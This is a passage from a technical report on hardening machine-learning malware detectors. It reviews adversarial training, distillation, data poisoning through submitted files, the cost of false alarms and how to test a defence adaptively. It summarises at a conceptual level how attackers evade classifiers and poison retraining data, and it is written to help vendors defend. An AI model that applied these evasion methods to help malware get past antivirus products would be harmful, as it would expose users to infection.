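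Kaspersky tried two less demanding ways to harden the network it had attacked, but the network remained easy to fool after each. Kaspersky published no figures for either method, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

The first defense was distillation, in which a second network learns from the first network's scores instead of from labels of "malicious" and "harmless". Published results had suggested that this makes gradient-based attacks less effective for some tasks, but the same attack still easily fooled Kaspersky's distilled network. Distillation doesn't train the network on evasive files, so it doesn't directly correct the mistakes that an attacker exploits.

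The second was to add noise during training, so that the network would get used to files with extra content. Kaspersky added a random number of invented sections to each file, with statistics drawn from a bell curve around typical values. It also gave every bit of the Bloom filter, which records a file's strings, a 5% chance of being switched on.

This resembles adversarial training, but it adds random noise instead of searching for the worst-case change. Suppose that 20 particular bits lower the score most. Random noise at 5% switches on an average of one of them per file, and the chance that it switches on all 20 is about 1 in 10²⁶. An attacker who follows the gradient targets those 20 directly. The network therefore learns to handle typical additions but never trains on the combination that the attacker will use. This probably explains the failure, though Kaspersky didn't test it.

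### Which evasive files retraining can fix

Even a thorough search for evasive files may not help if the classifier's features don't distinguish those files from harmless ones. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, found this with a malware detector for Flash, a format that websites once used widely for video and games.

The detector was trained and tested on 6,635 files, a third of them malicious. Its 50 features were counts of things such as embedded scripts, images and calls to system functions. The simulated attacker could raise these counts but not lower them. The experiments covered several learning algorithms, including support vector machines, which draw a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of either class. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the support vector machines missed every altered file after 100 changes.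 A random forest still caught 40%, but the attack on it used a surrogate model, so a direct attack might have evaded it more often.

The team then retrained two of the classifiers with 3,000 extra samples, made by altering 1,000 malicious files to three different degrees. The retraining helped only a little.

Maiorca and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing two kinds of evasion. In blind-spot evasion, the altered file falls in a region of the feature space where the training set had few or no examples. The model's output there is close to arbitrary, and retraining can correct it without affecting ordinary files. In mimicry evasion, the altered file has the same feature values as harmless files, so a model that learns to flag those values will flag the harmless files too. The harmless game tool in the earlier monotonic classifier example had this problem.

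A formula separates the two effects. Let *f*\* be the best possible classifier for ordinary files and *f′* the best possible one for the altered data. *E* is the error rate on ordinary data, and *E*ₐ the error rate once attackers have altered their files. The attack raises the error of *f*\* by

*E*ₐ(*f*\*) − *E*(*f*\*) = [*E*ₐ(*f′*) − *E*(*f*\*)] + [*E*ₐ(*f*\*) − *E*ₐ(*f′*)]

The first bracket is the damage that remains even with the best possible classifier, so only better features can reduce it. The second is the damage that retraining can repair. In a hypothetical example, a classifier misclassifies 2% of ordinary files and 30% of files after the attack, and the best possible retrained classifier would still misclassify 12% after the attack. Retraining can remove at most 18 points of the 28-point increase, because the other 10 come from the features.

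Nobody knows the best possible classifier, so Maiorca and colleagues estimated the first bracket from how much the altered malware overlapped with harmless files. They measured this overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 when two distributions don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. Half the coefficient is an upper limit on the unavoidable error, and the table shows how much the attack raised that limit.

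| Changes per file | Attack on the original classifier | Attack on the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 100 | 7.6 points | 13.1 points |

To fool the retrained classifier, the attack had to make malware look more like harmless files, and it did. The exact values deserve little weight because the calculation assumes that both kinds of file follow bell curves with the same spread. The direction of the change is more convincing because it fits the poor results of retraining.

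An attacker who can only add content can't imitate a harmless file if the malware contains something that harmless files never have. Maiorca and colleagues found no such feature among their 50. By contrast, the altered samples in the McAfee experiment stayed far from the harmless ones, and retraining worked well. A vendor can measure the distance between altered malware and harmless files before paying for retraining. If the two already overlap, the money is better spent on new features.

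The retrained classifiers also caught more new malware, though this wasn't the main aim of retraining. When the team trained on malware from before 2016 and tested on 787 malicious files from 2016, the support vector machine caught 85.1% with retraining and 69.5% without it. The random forest improved from 65.7% to 75.0%. New malware is often a modified version of old malware, so training on artificial variants may help a model recognise real ones. But the test set contained no new harmless files, and a model that flagged more files of every kind would also have improved.

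### Protection that doesn't carry over to another attack

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino tested adversarial training on a detector that a vendor updates every month. The detector converts each Windows program into an image, which a neural network classifies. At each update, the detector trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. The training aims to represent both sets in the same way, so that what the detector learns from old malware also applies to new malware.

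The researchers used malware collected between March and December 2024. In each of five tests, they updated the detector with files from one month and tested it on malware from the next. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. They compared nine configurations of the detector, one of them undefended, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

The first of two attacks had full access to the model and could shift every feature value in the image, by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255 in its weaker form and up to 8 in its stronger form. The second altered real programs while keeping their behaviour, and had access only to the detector's score. Six configurations trained on the first kind of attack and two on the second.

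The weaker feature attack evaded the undefended detector every time. Training on the same kind of change cut the attack's success rate to 3.2%. The table shows average results for the main configurations against the stronger feature attack and the altered programs, across the five months and three false-positive rates.

| Adversarial training | Evasion, stronger feature attack | Evasion, altered programs | Ordinary malware detected | Hours per update |
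|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weaker feature attack, older and newer files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Stronger feature attack, older and newer files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Altered programs, newer files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered programs, older and newer files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The model that had reduced the weaker feature attack's success rate to 3.2% failed 75.9% of the time when the same attack could make changes four times as large. Training on the larger changes helped, but it lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by about 13 percentage points.

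Training against one kind of attack also failed to protect against the other. Models trained on altered programs were defenceless against feature changes. Models trained on feature changes did about as well against altered programs as the undefended detector, and some did slightly worse. One attack shifts almost every value in the image a little, while the other makes larger changes in a few places.

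The results for altered programs matter more to a vendor, because the feature attack may produce images that match no working program. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate on real programs from 12.9% to 5.1%, a modest gain on a detector that was already hard to fool. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues think that small, scattered changes have little effect on their image network. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much training would help a detector as vulnerable as MalConv.

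The evasion rates also come from malware that was fairly easy to detect. To compare the nine configurations on equal terms, the team attacked only malware that all nine had detected beforehand, and one of the nine detected just 31.3% of ordinary malware. This left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false-positive rate. Malware that a detector only just catches would probably be easier to disguise.

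In that last configuration, altering the older programs as well as the newer ones reduced evasion by less than two more percentage points, but detection of ordinary malware fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false-positive rate. An update took 76.8 times as long as for the undefended detector, and nearly all the extra time was spent attacking the older programs.

Much of the lost detection may have been avoidable. The altered versions replaced the older malware in the training set, so the model was no longer trained on those files in their unaltered form. Detection fell far less in other experiments that kept both versions. For a vendor facing this kind of attack, training on altered versions of only the newer malware was clearly the better choice, since it added half an hour to each update and lost almost no detection.

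### Changes larger than the training allowed for

In Google's tests, Magika, the file-type classifier in Gmail, had the same weakness when attackers changed more bytes than it was trained to withstand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr and colleagues trained private versions of Magika's network to withstand changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. For each batch of files, they used the public network to find the most damaging byte changes, then trained the private network on both the original and the altered files.

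| Bytes changed in training | Accuracy on ordinary files |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 15 | below 90% |

Each private network resisted small changes better than the original did, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. An attacker has no reason to stop at 15 bytes, so the vendor would have to keep raising the number of changed bytes covered in training, and accuracy was already falling quickly.

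Nasr and colleagues also note that an attacker can apply the same training to surrogate models, which should make attacks developed on them transfer better to the real classifier. After this first trial, they replaced adversarial training with keyed preprocessing, which reduced accuracy less. Their figures measure how accurately the network identifies file types, so they don't show how many false alarms adversarial training would add in a malware classifier. Accuracy doesn't always fall this much. In the ERDALT comparison, a random forest with adversarial training still separated malicious from harmless files well.

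### Hardening a commercial behaviour model

The best published result for adversarial training comes from a model that is part of a well-known commercial antivirus product, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't name. The model reads a summary of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files and registry keys it used, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. (The registry is where Windows stores its settings.)

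The attacker in the training loop was a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It was trained to get a report past the model in as few steps as possible, adding or replacing one entry at each step. It could not remove entries or replace the names of system functions, because the team thought that doing so without the source code would risk breaking the malware. When a program used the same file name in several places, the agent had to change it in all of them. The team checked by hand on a few running programs that such changes were possible and left the malware working.

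The loop ran for 15 rounds. The table shows how often a newly trained agent evaded the model afterward. For comparison, the team hardened a second copy of the model with ordinary gradient-based training, which ignores whether a program could produce the altered report.

| Adversarial training | Evasion, up to 1,000 changes | Evasion, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|---|
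| None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The limits were generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. Before the training, ten changes were often enough to evade the classifier. Gradient-based training barely helped, which supports the view that vendors should train on changes attackers can make.

The training also changed what the model relied on. A separate tool found the smallest part of each report that still produced the same verdict. At first, these parts were mostly file names, which an attacker can easily replace. Over the 15 rounds, file names became less important and executed commands more so, while registry keys and system functions remained important. A similar model that sorted malware into families came to depend most on system functions, the only category whose entries the agent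 couldn't replace. The training therefore partly automated what the Berkeley team did by hand when it picked features that attackers can't easily change.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove a link between their attacker and the model's robustness. If the best possible attacker, restricted to a given set of changes, succeeds on a share 1 − *p* of files, the model withstands such attacks with probability *p*. This is true almost by definition, and applying it requires knowing that the agent has found the best possible attack. If the agent never succeeds, there may be no evasive version, or the agent may have failed to find one. Training a fresh agent makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

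The test also covered a narrow range of programs. All 17,600 malicious programs came from just three families, which the team chose because their malicious behavior doesn't depend on an internet connection. The 8,600 harmless programs came from a public software collection. A model can probably separate these groups more easily than it could separate the full range of malware from customers' software, so the finding that accuracy didn't fall may not hold in practice. The team also didn't fix a low false-positive rate, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can still raise far more false alarms than a vendor would accept.

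The attacker in the final test could make only the changes that the training had covered. Malware authors have the source code, so they could also remove behaviour or achieve the same result in another way. The experiment shows that adversarial training can almost completely prevent evasion through a well-defined set of changes, but not how well it works against other changes.

### New attacks on hardened Android detectors

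*REPLICANT* examined that question for Android malware. Its training loop also used reinforcement learning and 15 rounds, and its attacker added pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious ones. In each round, the team trained a new attacker against the current detector and kept every distinct evasive sample produced during training, not just those from the finished attacker. The detector could then learn from many different versions of each malicious app.

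With a fixed amount of training, the attacker stopped finding new evasive samples after about five rounds. The team therefore doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, and the attacker kept finding new samples until the end. A vendor that had stopped when the samples ran out might have concluded too early that its detector was secure.

After the full training, two attackers with complete access to the detectors succeeded less than 17% of the time. One was REPLICANT's own, and the other used an older method from Pierazzi and colleagues that picks the addition that lowers the score most at each step. REPLICANT evaded detectors without this training 96.6% of the time when its surrogate was the same type as the target, even though it saw only the target's verdicts. Comparing these results gives only a rough measure of the training's benefit because the two tests used malware from different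 periods.

Detectors trained on the older method instead were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Both attacks had the same pieces of code available and differed only in how those pieces were selected. Training against a simple strategy can therefore leave a detector vulnerable to a better one, even when the better one uses no new kind of change. A vendor that trains its model against an older published attack should expect less protection than it measures in its own tests.

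The defence also weakened against kinds of change that were not in the training. When detectors were trained on only some of the available code pieces, protection fell as the attacker was allowed to use more of the others as well.

Routine updates can also undo the hardening. Malware changes over time, so vendors regularly retrain their models on recent files. In tests, updating hardened detectors in the usual way, with a selection of newly labelled apps, restored detection of current malware but reduced resistance to attack. Running one round of adversarial training on each period's new malware, and adding the results to the update, preserved both. Vendors should therefore include adversarial training in every update and budget for it.

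### Why submitted files need vetting

A vendor needs examples of new attacks to keep adversarial training useful, and the most realistic ones are the files that customers and attackers send to its cloud service. But an attacker who knows that the vendor trains on these files can submit files to influence what the model learns. Maiorca and colleagues note that this kind of poisoning becomes possible when a system retrains on data collected during use. Microsoft has already seen attackers send fake traffic for this purpose.

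The weak point in retraining is how new files are labeled. Suppose a vendor labels them with its own product's verdicts. An evasive file that passes as harmless then enters the training set labeled harmless, and the next version of the model is more likely to pass similar files. This happens even if the attacker never intended to poison the training data.

An attacker could also try to cause false alarms. If the vendor labels every file that looks manipulated as malicious, someone could submit harmless programs that look manipulated and share features with a competitor's software. The model might then learn to block the competitor's software. Maiorca and colleagues class this as an attack on the system's availability, because it denies legitimate users their programs.

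Small updates are especially vulnerable to mislabelled files. The monthly updates in the experiment by Li and colleagues used 500 newly labelled files, so an attacker who got 25 mislabelled files into one would control 5% of the new data. The same 25 files would make no noticeable difference among the 300 million that Kaspersky used, unless they were almost the only examples of their kind.

Vetting should start with evidence that doesn't come from the model under attack. A sandbox run or an analyst's report can confirm that a suspected evasive file does harm, and the vendor can hold back files without that confirmation. The vendor can also group near-identical files and limit how much any group, customer account or signing certificate contributes to an update. Before releasing the retrained model, it can compare the new verdicts with the old ones on a trusted set of files that outsiders can't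 add to. A sudden change for one publisher's programs or one malware family would justify delaying the update and examining the new training files.

Evasive samples that the vendor generates itself are safer than submitted files, because the vendor makes them from confirmed malware and so knows their correct label. It still has to check that the altered versions work, or at least that a working program could have produced their features. But generated samples contain only the changes the vendor has thought of, and the REPLICANT results show how quickly protection weakens against other changes. A vendor will probably need both kinds, using submitted files mainly to discover new techniques that it can then reproduce on malware it chooses.

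How well such vetting works is an open question. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explicitly assumed there was no poisoning, and Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could influence the model only through the files it classifies. Their results apply to a vendor whose training data is already clean.

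## What do these defences cost in false alarms?

Researchers usually test these defences at a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, nearly every alarm would be wrong, because a vendor's customers have far more harmless files than malicious ones.

### One day's files at two settings

In this example, which uses invented figures, a vendor's service receives 200 million new files a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The service has to find 20,000 malicious files among about 199.98 million harmless ones. The looser setting in the table matches the version of the three-stage system that Ponte and colleagues found fastest to train, and the stricter setting matches Kaspersky's test network.

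| | 1% false positives, 96% detection | 1 in 100,000 false positives, 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 19,200 | 12,000 |
| Malicious files missed | 800 | 8,000 |
| Harmless files flagged | about 2 million | about 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.95% | 86% |

If π is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

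π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*F*)

The looser setting catches 7,200 more malicious files a day, but it raises about 280 extra false alarms for each one. Rigaki and Garcia say antivirus products need very low false-positive rates because a blocked or deleted file may be one the system needs, and because users get tired of false alarms. People who learn that alarms are nearly always wrong will probably ignore the correct ones too.

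The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on π, the fraction of files that are malicious. If 1 file in 100 were malicious, as might happen on a service where people submit files they already suspect, about 49% of alarms at the looser setting would be right. If 1 file in 10,000 were malicious, a vendor that still detected 96% of malware would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for half its alarms to be right.

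### Why results at 1% say little about a stricter product

A limit of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files is a thousand times stricter than a limit of 1%. Meeting it requires a higher detection threshold, which makes evasion easier.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, for example, Li and colleagues used small changes to feature values to evade one of their hardened detectors. The attack succeeded 18% of the time at a false-positive rate of 2%, 27% at 1% and 40% at 0.5%. These results are only roughly comparable because the set of malware they attacked differed between settings. Still, evasion more than doubled when the false-positive limit became four times stricter, and a limit of one in 100,000 is 500 times stricter than 0.5%.

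Most academic datasets are too small to test a limit of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. Li and colleagues had 16,000 harmless files in total, so that limit would have allowed them 0.16 false alarms. Less strict limits also caused trouble. When the researchers updated their detector with fewer than 500 newly labelled files, the threshold they needed for a low false-positive rate came close to the maximum score of 1, which made the detector unusable.

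Hardening a model also changes its scores, so a fair comparison needs a new threshold. In a hypothetical example, a threshold of 0.80 flags 93% of malware and 1% of harmless files. After hardening, the same threshold flags 95% of malware but 3% of harmless files. Raising it to 0.88 brings false positives back to 1%, but detection drops to 89%. Someone who kept the old threshold would report a two-point gain in detection, although at the same false positive rate hardening lowered it by four points. Evasion rates can be misleading for the same reason, because a model that flags more files of every kind also catches more altered malware.

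Li and colleagues therefore reset the threshold of every model, using the same harmless files each time. Ponte and colleagues chose the setting that brought each version of their system closest to a 1% false-alarm rate, which left some slightly above and others slightly below. That is precise enough for most research, but at the assumed volume, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is 200,000 false alarms a day.

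The vendor also has to keep checking the threshold after release, because harmless software changes too. The Berkeley team's monotonic model, for example, raised more false alarms as it aged.

### What happens when two detectors are combined

A product can block a file when either of two detectors flags it, or only when both do. If the detectors have false-positive rates *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both flag a harmless file is *ab*. The chance that at least one does is *a* + *b* − *ab*, because *a* + *b* double-counts the files that both flag.

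If the mistakes are correlated, the detectors agree more often than chance would predict:

both flag: *ab* + *c*

either flags: *a* + *b* − *ab* − *c*

where *c* = ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

Here ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent detectors and 1 for detectors that always agree. The same formulas give the combined detection rate if *a* and *b* are detection rates instead. The table shows the results for two detectors that each catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 1% of harmless files.

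| Rule | Correlation | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 0 | 99% | 1.99% |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.50% |
| Both flag | 0 | 81% | 0.01% |
| Both flag | 0.5 | 85.5% | 0.51% |
| Either rule | 1 | 90% | 1% |

Requiring two detectors to agree before blocking a file cuts false alarms a hundredfold if the detectors are independent, but a correlation of 0.5 between them removes most of that benefit. It also lets attackers succeed by fooling only one detector. Letting either detector block a file avoids this problem but can nearly double false alarms. When either can block, the ideal second detector would raise the same false alarms as the first but miss different malware.

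Real products often raise false alarms on the same programs. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the harmless programs that each of 20 home products wrongly flagged in March 2026. K7 flagged 24 and Panda 54, with 13 in common. A combined product would have raised 65 false alarms if it flagged whatever either one flagged, and 13 if it required both to agree. The laboratory doesn't state how many harmless programs it tested, but if it tested 1,000, two products with these totals and independent errors would share about one false alarm on average.

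Fifteen of the 20 products flagged one harmless package, Thinkgrinder. Several products license the same detection engine, but 8 of the 13 distinct engines still flagged it. AV-Comparatives reports that vendors increasingly defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors flag the same file, so agreement between products may mean only that one copied another. By contrast, Kaspersky's two false alarms and Microsoft's three had none in common.

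### How to share a false-alarm budget

When either detector can block a file, the combined false-positive rate cannot exceed *a* + *b*, however correlated the detectors are. A vendor can therefore stay within a fixed limit by dividing it between them. In the assumed case, a limit of 2,000 false alarms a day might become 1,000 for each detector. If five detectors shared the limit equally, each would need a false-positive rate of at most one in 500,000.

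Each detector then needs a higher threshold and catches less malware. Suppose an ordinary model with the whole budget detects 60% of unaltered malware and 7% of altered malware. If it shares the budget equally with a hardened model, the pair detects 58% of unaltered malware and 35% of altered malware. These numbers are also invented, apart from the 60% and 7%, which come from Kaspersky's white-box test. If attackers alter a share *s* of all malware, the two arrangements detect the same amount when

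60(1 − *s*) + 7*s* = 58(1 − *s*) + 35*s*

which gives *s* ≈ 6.7%. The hardened model is worth its share of the budget only if attackers alter more than about 7% of malware, and a vendor may not know whether they do.

The vendor should shift its false-alarm budget towards whichever detector would catch more additional malware per extra false alarm, until the two would catch the same amount. The resulting split may be unequal. The Berkeley team faced a similar choice with its combined classifier, and gave up some guaranteed coverage to stay within its limit.

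### The costs researchers have reported

The table brings together the main results for the defences. An arrow shows the change from the unprotected model to the protected one.

| Defence | Ordinary detection or accuracy | False-positive setting | Delay and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed preprocessing (Nasr and colleagues) | Smaller loss than with adversarial training | Not applicable, since the model sorts file types | Under a microsecond per file; retraining for each new key |
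| Query history, MalProtect (Rashid and Such) | Not reported at a fixed rate | Close to the underlying classifier's | Up to 0.4–0.6 seconds per file; grows with the history |
| Three-stage system (Ponte and colleagues) | About 96% detection in the version fastest to train | About 1% | At least 4 seconds per file and 100 hours of training for the most robust version |
| Dropout check (Kaspersky) | Effect on harmless files not reported | 1 in 100,000 before adding the check | Several scores per file |
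| Monotonic model alone (Incer and colleagues) | 74.6% → 61.9% detection | About 1% | Not reported |
| Ordinary and monotonic models (Incer and colleagues) | 74.6% → 75.2% detection | About 1% | Two models to run |
| Randomised smoothing, RS-Del (Huang, Marchant and colleagues) | 98.9% → 96.5% accuracy | Adjustable | About 1,000 altered copies to classify per file |
| Training on altered programs, newer malware only (Li and colleagues) | 70.3% → 70.0% detection | 0.5–2% | 0.24 → 0.76 hours per update |
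| Training on larger feature changes (Li and colleagues) | 70.3% → 57.5% detection | 0.5–2% | 0.24 → 0.90 hours per update |
| Training on edited behaviour reports (Tsingenopoulos and colleagues) | 99.0% → 99.1% accuracy | No low rate fixed | 45 hours of training |

None of these results shows how much a defence reduces detection when false alarms are kept within a commercial limit. The accuracy figures are especially hard to use because they combine missed malware and false alarms in one number.

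In the table, the Berkeley team's combined classifier detected 0.6 percentage points more malware than the ordinary model, but its false-positive rate was 0.1 points higher. In the assumed case, that means 120 more detections and 200,000 more false alarms a day. The vendor would have to make the classifier stricter before using it, which might eliminate the apparent gain in detection.

Defences that add noise to the model's answers also add false alarms. Rigaki and Garcia note that changing a model's output to hinder copying makes it less useful. Suppose 0.1% of harmless files score just below the threshold and the vendor randomly reverses one in five of their verdicts. That alone would add 40,000 false alarms a day, 20 times the strict budget.

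### What false alarms do to customers

In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms, with an average of 14. Several false alarms from the same application count as one. AV-Comparatives lowers the award of any product that raises more than ten false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV each stopped 9,998 of 10,000 malicious files, more than any other product, but missed the top award because each raised 19 false alarms.

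Products with more false alarms didn't reliably protect better. Kaspersky had the fewest and stopped 99.97% of the malware, while Panda had the most and stopped 99.17%. Changing the threshold of a single detector trades false alarms against detection, but differences between vendors' models, data and lists of known files can matter more.

AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can sometimes cause as much trouble as a real infection, and a single report can create considerable work for a vendor's engineers and support staff. In *Test Modules under Windows*, the German laboratory AV-TEST also says that false alarms can disrupt work. It checks whether products wrongly block several hundred popular websites as well. Most false alarms in such tests involve rare files, because vendors usually notice mistakes on popular ones quickly. But a rule that flags a rare program may later flag a popular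 one.

A single mistake can do a lot of damage. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that a Defender update on 30 April 2026 caused the product to flag legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses these root certificates to check the certificates that DigiCert issues to websites and software publishers. On some machines, Defender also removed the root certificates from the list that Windows trusts.

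Microsoft Defender mistakenly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware and removed them. Microsoft had been trying to block malware signed with compromised certificates, but its detection rule was too broad. Without the root certificates, browsers may warn people away from safe websites and Windows may fail to verify legitimate software, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that some users thought their computers were infected and reinstalled the operating system. A corrected update restored the certificates.

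The mistake came from a signature update, so it isn't evidence about any particular classifier. It does show a limit of the false-positive rate, in which a wrongly flagged file counts once whether one customer has it or millions do. A vendor should also count how many machines each false alarm affects.

### Ways to contain the damage

An allowlist is a list of known harmless files that the product never blocks. It works well for common software but not for new programs, whose hashes aren't on the list yet. A vendor can extend it by trusting everything from certain publishers. If the extended list cleared 99% of the harmless files in the assumed case and no malware, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day instead of 2 million, and about 49% of its alarms would be right. The real percentage would probably be lower, because software from unknown publishers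 is harder to tell from malware. Trusting publishers also gives attackers a reason to steal their certificates.

Vendors can also limit the effect of a doubtful signature. Ponte and colleagues discarded signatures that raised false alarms, but they note that a vendor could instead feed signature matches to a classifier as features. One match would then count as evidence but wouldn't block a file by itself.

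Another option is to block only files with very high scores and send the uncertain ones for further analysis. At the 1% setting, the service would have to analyse about 2 million files a day. With an emulator that takes 8.1 seconds per file, as in the three-stage system, it would need about 190 emulators running around the clock. With a sandbox that takes five minutes per file, it would need about 7,000 machines. Research at 1% is more relevant to this use, because that threshold may be sensible for closer analysis even though it is far too loose for blocking.

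The later analysis still has to be very accurate. To reduce 2 million false alarms to 2,000, it can wrongly flag only 0.1% of the harmless files it receives. These are also the harmless files that look most like malware, since the earlier model has already flagged them. The target will be even harder to reach if the two stages use similar features.

Human review is practical only after automatic systems have removed most false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm and works eight hours a day, the looser setting would require about 21,000 analysts and the stricter one about 146. Even then, a vendor would probably want them to focus on files that affect many customers or would cause serious problems if blocked by mistake.

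Review after a block can also help, if the affected developer can get it. In *Official route to request Defender detection review*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's forum, a developer wrote that Defender had quarantined two newly built programs but passed other builds, including one checked with the same version of Defender's detection data. The developer also said that Microsoft's submission portal required a copy of the file, which was still in quarantine. The developer acknowledged that the detections might be correct. Still, a vendor could make such appeals easier by letting customers refer to a quarantined file by an identifier that the product records before quarantining it.

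### When attackers provoke false alarms on purpose

Attackers can also try to get harmless software blocked, to hurt a competitor or make customers stop trusting the product. Altering a copy of the target program so that it looks malicious works only if the vendor draws conclusions about the genuine program from the altered copy, because the two have different hashes.

Retraining on submitted files can let an attacker cause false alarms on another company's program, and defences that compare files with one another may do the same. Someone who submitted many variants of the program to a query-history defence such as MalProtect might make the next genuine version look like part of an attack. Rashid and Such didn't test this. A vendor could reduce the risk by using the history only to trigger closer analysis and not to block files, but it would then act more slowly against real attacks.

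False alarms could spread between vendors whose products treat one another's verdicts as evidence. An attacker who gets a harmless program flagged by one product may then get it blocked by others. Vendors can prevent this by requiring their own evidence before they block a file that only other vendors have flagged.

An attacker may also want to overload the system rather than block a particular program. At the strict setting, the assumed vendor has about 14,000 alarms a day to review. Another 14,000 harmless files that look malicious would double the analysts' work and could delay their response to real malware. Limiting how much of the review queue any account or group of similar files can occupy would help, but the vendor also has to avoid raising the threshold to clear the queue, because that would make evasion easier for other attackers.

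## How should a vendor test a defence before relying on it?

A defence that keeps false alarms within acceptable limits may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Vendors can check for this with adaptive testing, in which a tester studies the finished defence and designs an attack to beat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that if the vendor later changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack that accounts for the change.

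The tester should know everything about the defence except any secret the vendor has declared in advance, such as an encryption key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions for such a secret. It must be easy to replace if it leaks, and attackers must not be able to learn it by querying the system. Few secrets in a malware detector clearly meet both conditions. Replacing Google's AES key means retraining the network, and queries might reveal the key. The secret byte positions that Google tried earlier clearly failed the second condition.

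### Why old evasive files are a poor test

Suppose attackers get 1,000 malicious files past a classifier by adding text from a popular game. The vendor makes the classifier ignore that text and rescans the same files. The classifier now flags 950 of them, so the defence appears to work 95% of the time. A tester who knows about the change then adds text from an office program, and the classifier flags 200 of the 1,000 files, which is a 20% detection rate against an attacker who has noticed the fix.

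Attackers built the old evasive files to fool the old classifier, so almost any change to the classifier will catch some of them, even if the new version is just as easy to fool. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat success against attackers who don't know about the defence as a bare minimum that does not show how well the defence will withstand later attacks.

Testing more files at random can still miss the rare failures that an attacker deliberately searches for. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

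Adaptive testing is also easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences, mostly for image classifiers, and got around all of them. Designers had run adaptive tests on nearly all 13, but many had reused an attack on an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own, and some targeted only one or two components of a complicated defence. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

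According to He et al., recent adaptive attacks have defeated features based on function calls, which many leading malware defences had treated as hard to manipulate.

A vendor should probably have its defence tested by people who didn't build it. Carlini and colleagues warn that designers who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe in it, and that they have to switch to trying as hard as possible to show that it fails. A separate team can try to break the defence from the start.

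### A test plan

1. Fix the false-positive rate. The vendor sets the threshold of both the old and the new detector to the same limit, using the same harmless files, before any attack begins. A strict limit takes many files to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless files, the vendor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a limit of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless files without a single false alarm.

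2. Write down what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without this, no experiment could prove the vendor's claim wrong. It is worth testing several levels of knowledge, because Ponte and colleagues found that attacks carried over to their complete system more often as the attacker learned more of its parts.

3. Confirm that the altered files still run and do harm. If 60 of 100 altered files pass the detector but only 25 of those 60 still work, the attack succeeded 25% of the time. The team that attacked Gmail's file sorter confirmed malicious behaviour only for the files in its end-to-end demonstration, so its broader success rates need some caution.

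4. Attack the whole system as well as each part. Testing one model alone can make a product look weaker than it is, because an earlier stage might have stopped the file. It can also make the product look stronger, because attackers can concentrate on the few files that pass every stage. The tester should send the unaltered malware through the system too. If that also passes, the alterations didn't cause the failure.

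5. Use files that are newer than the training data. Otherwise the model may already have learned from later relatives of the test malware. The harmless files should come from the same period as the malicious ones, or the model may partly be telling old software from new. Ponte and colleagues tested on malware from 2022 and added harmless programs collected in 2024, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure how their systems age.

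6. Run several different attacks and report the worst-case detection rate, which counts a file as detected only if the system catches every altered version. The attacks should differ in kind, since several versions of one method add little. At least one should be an attack that the vendor didn't use in training.

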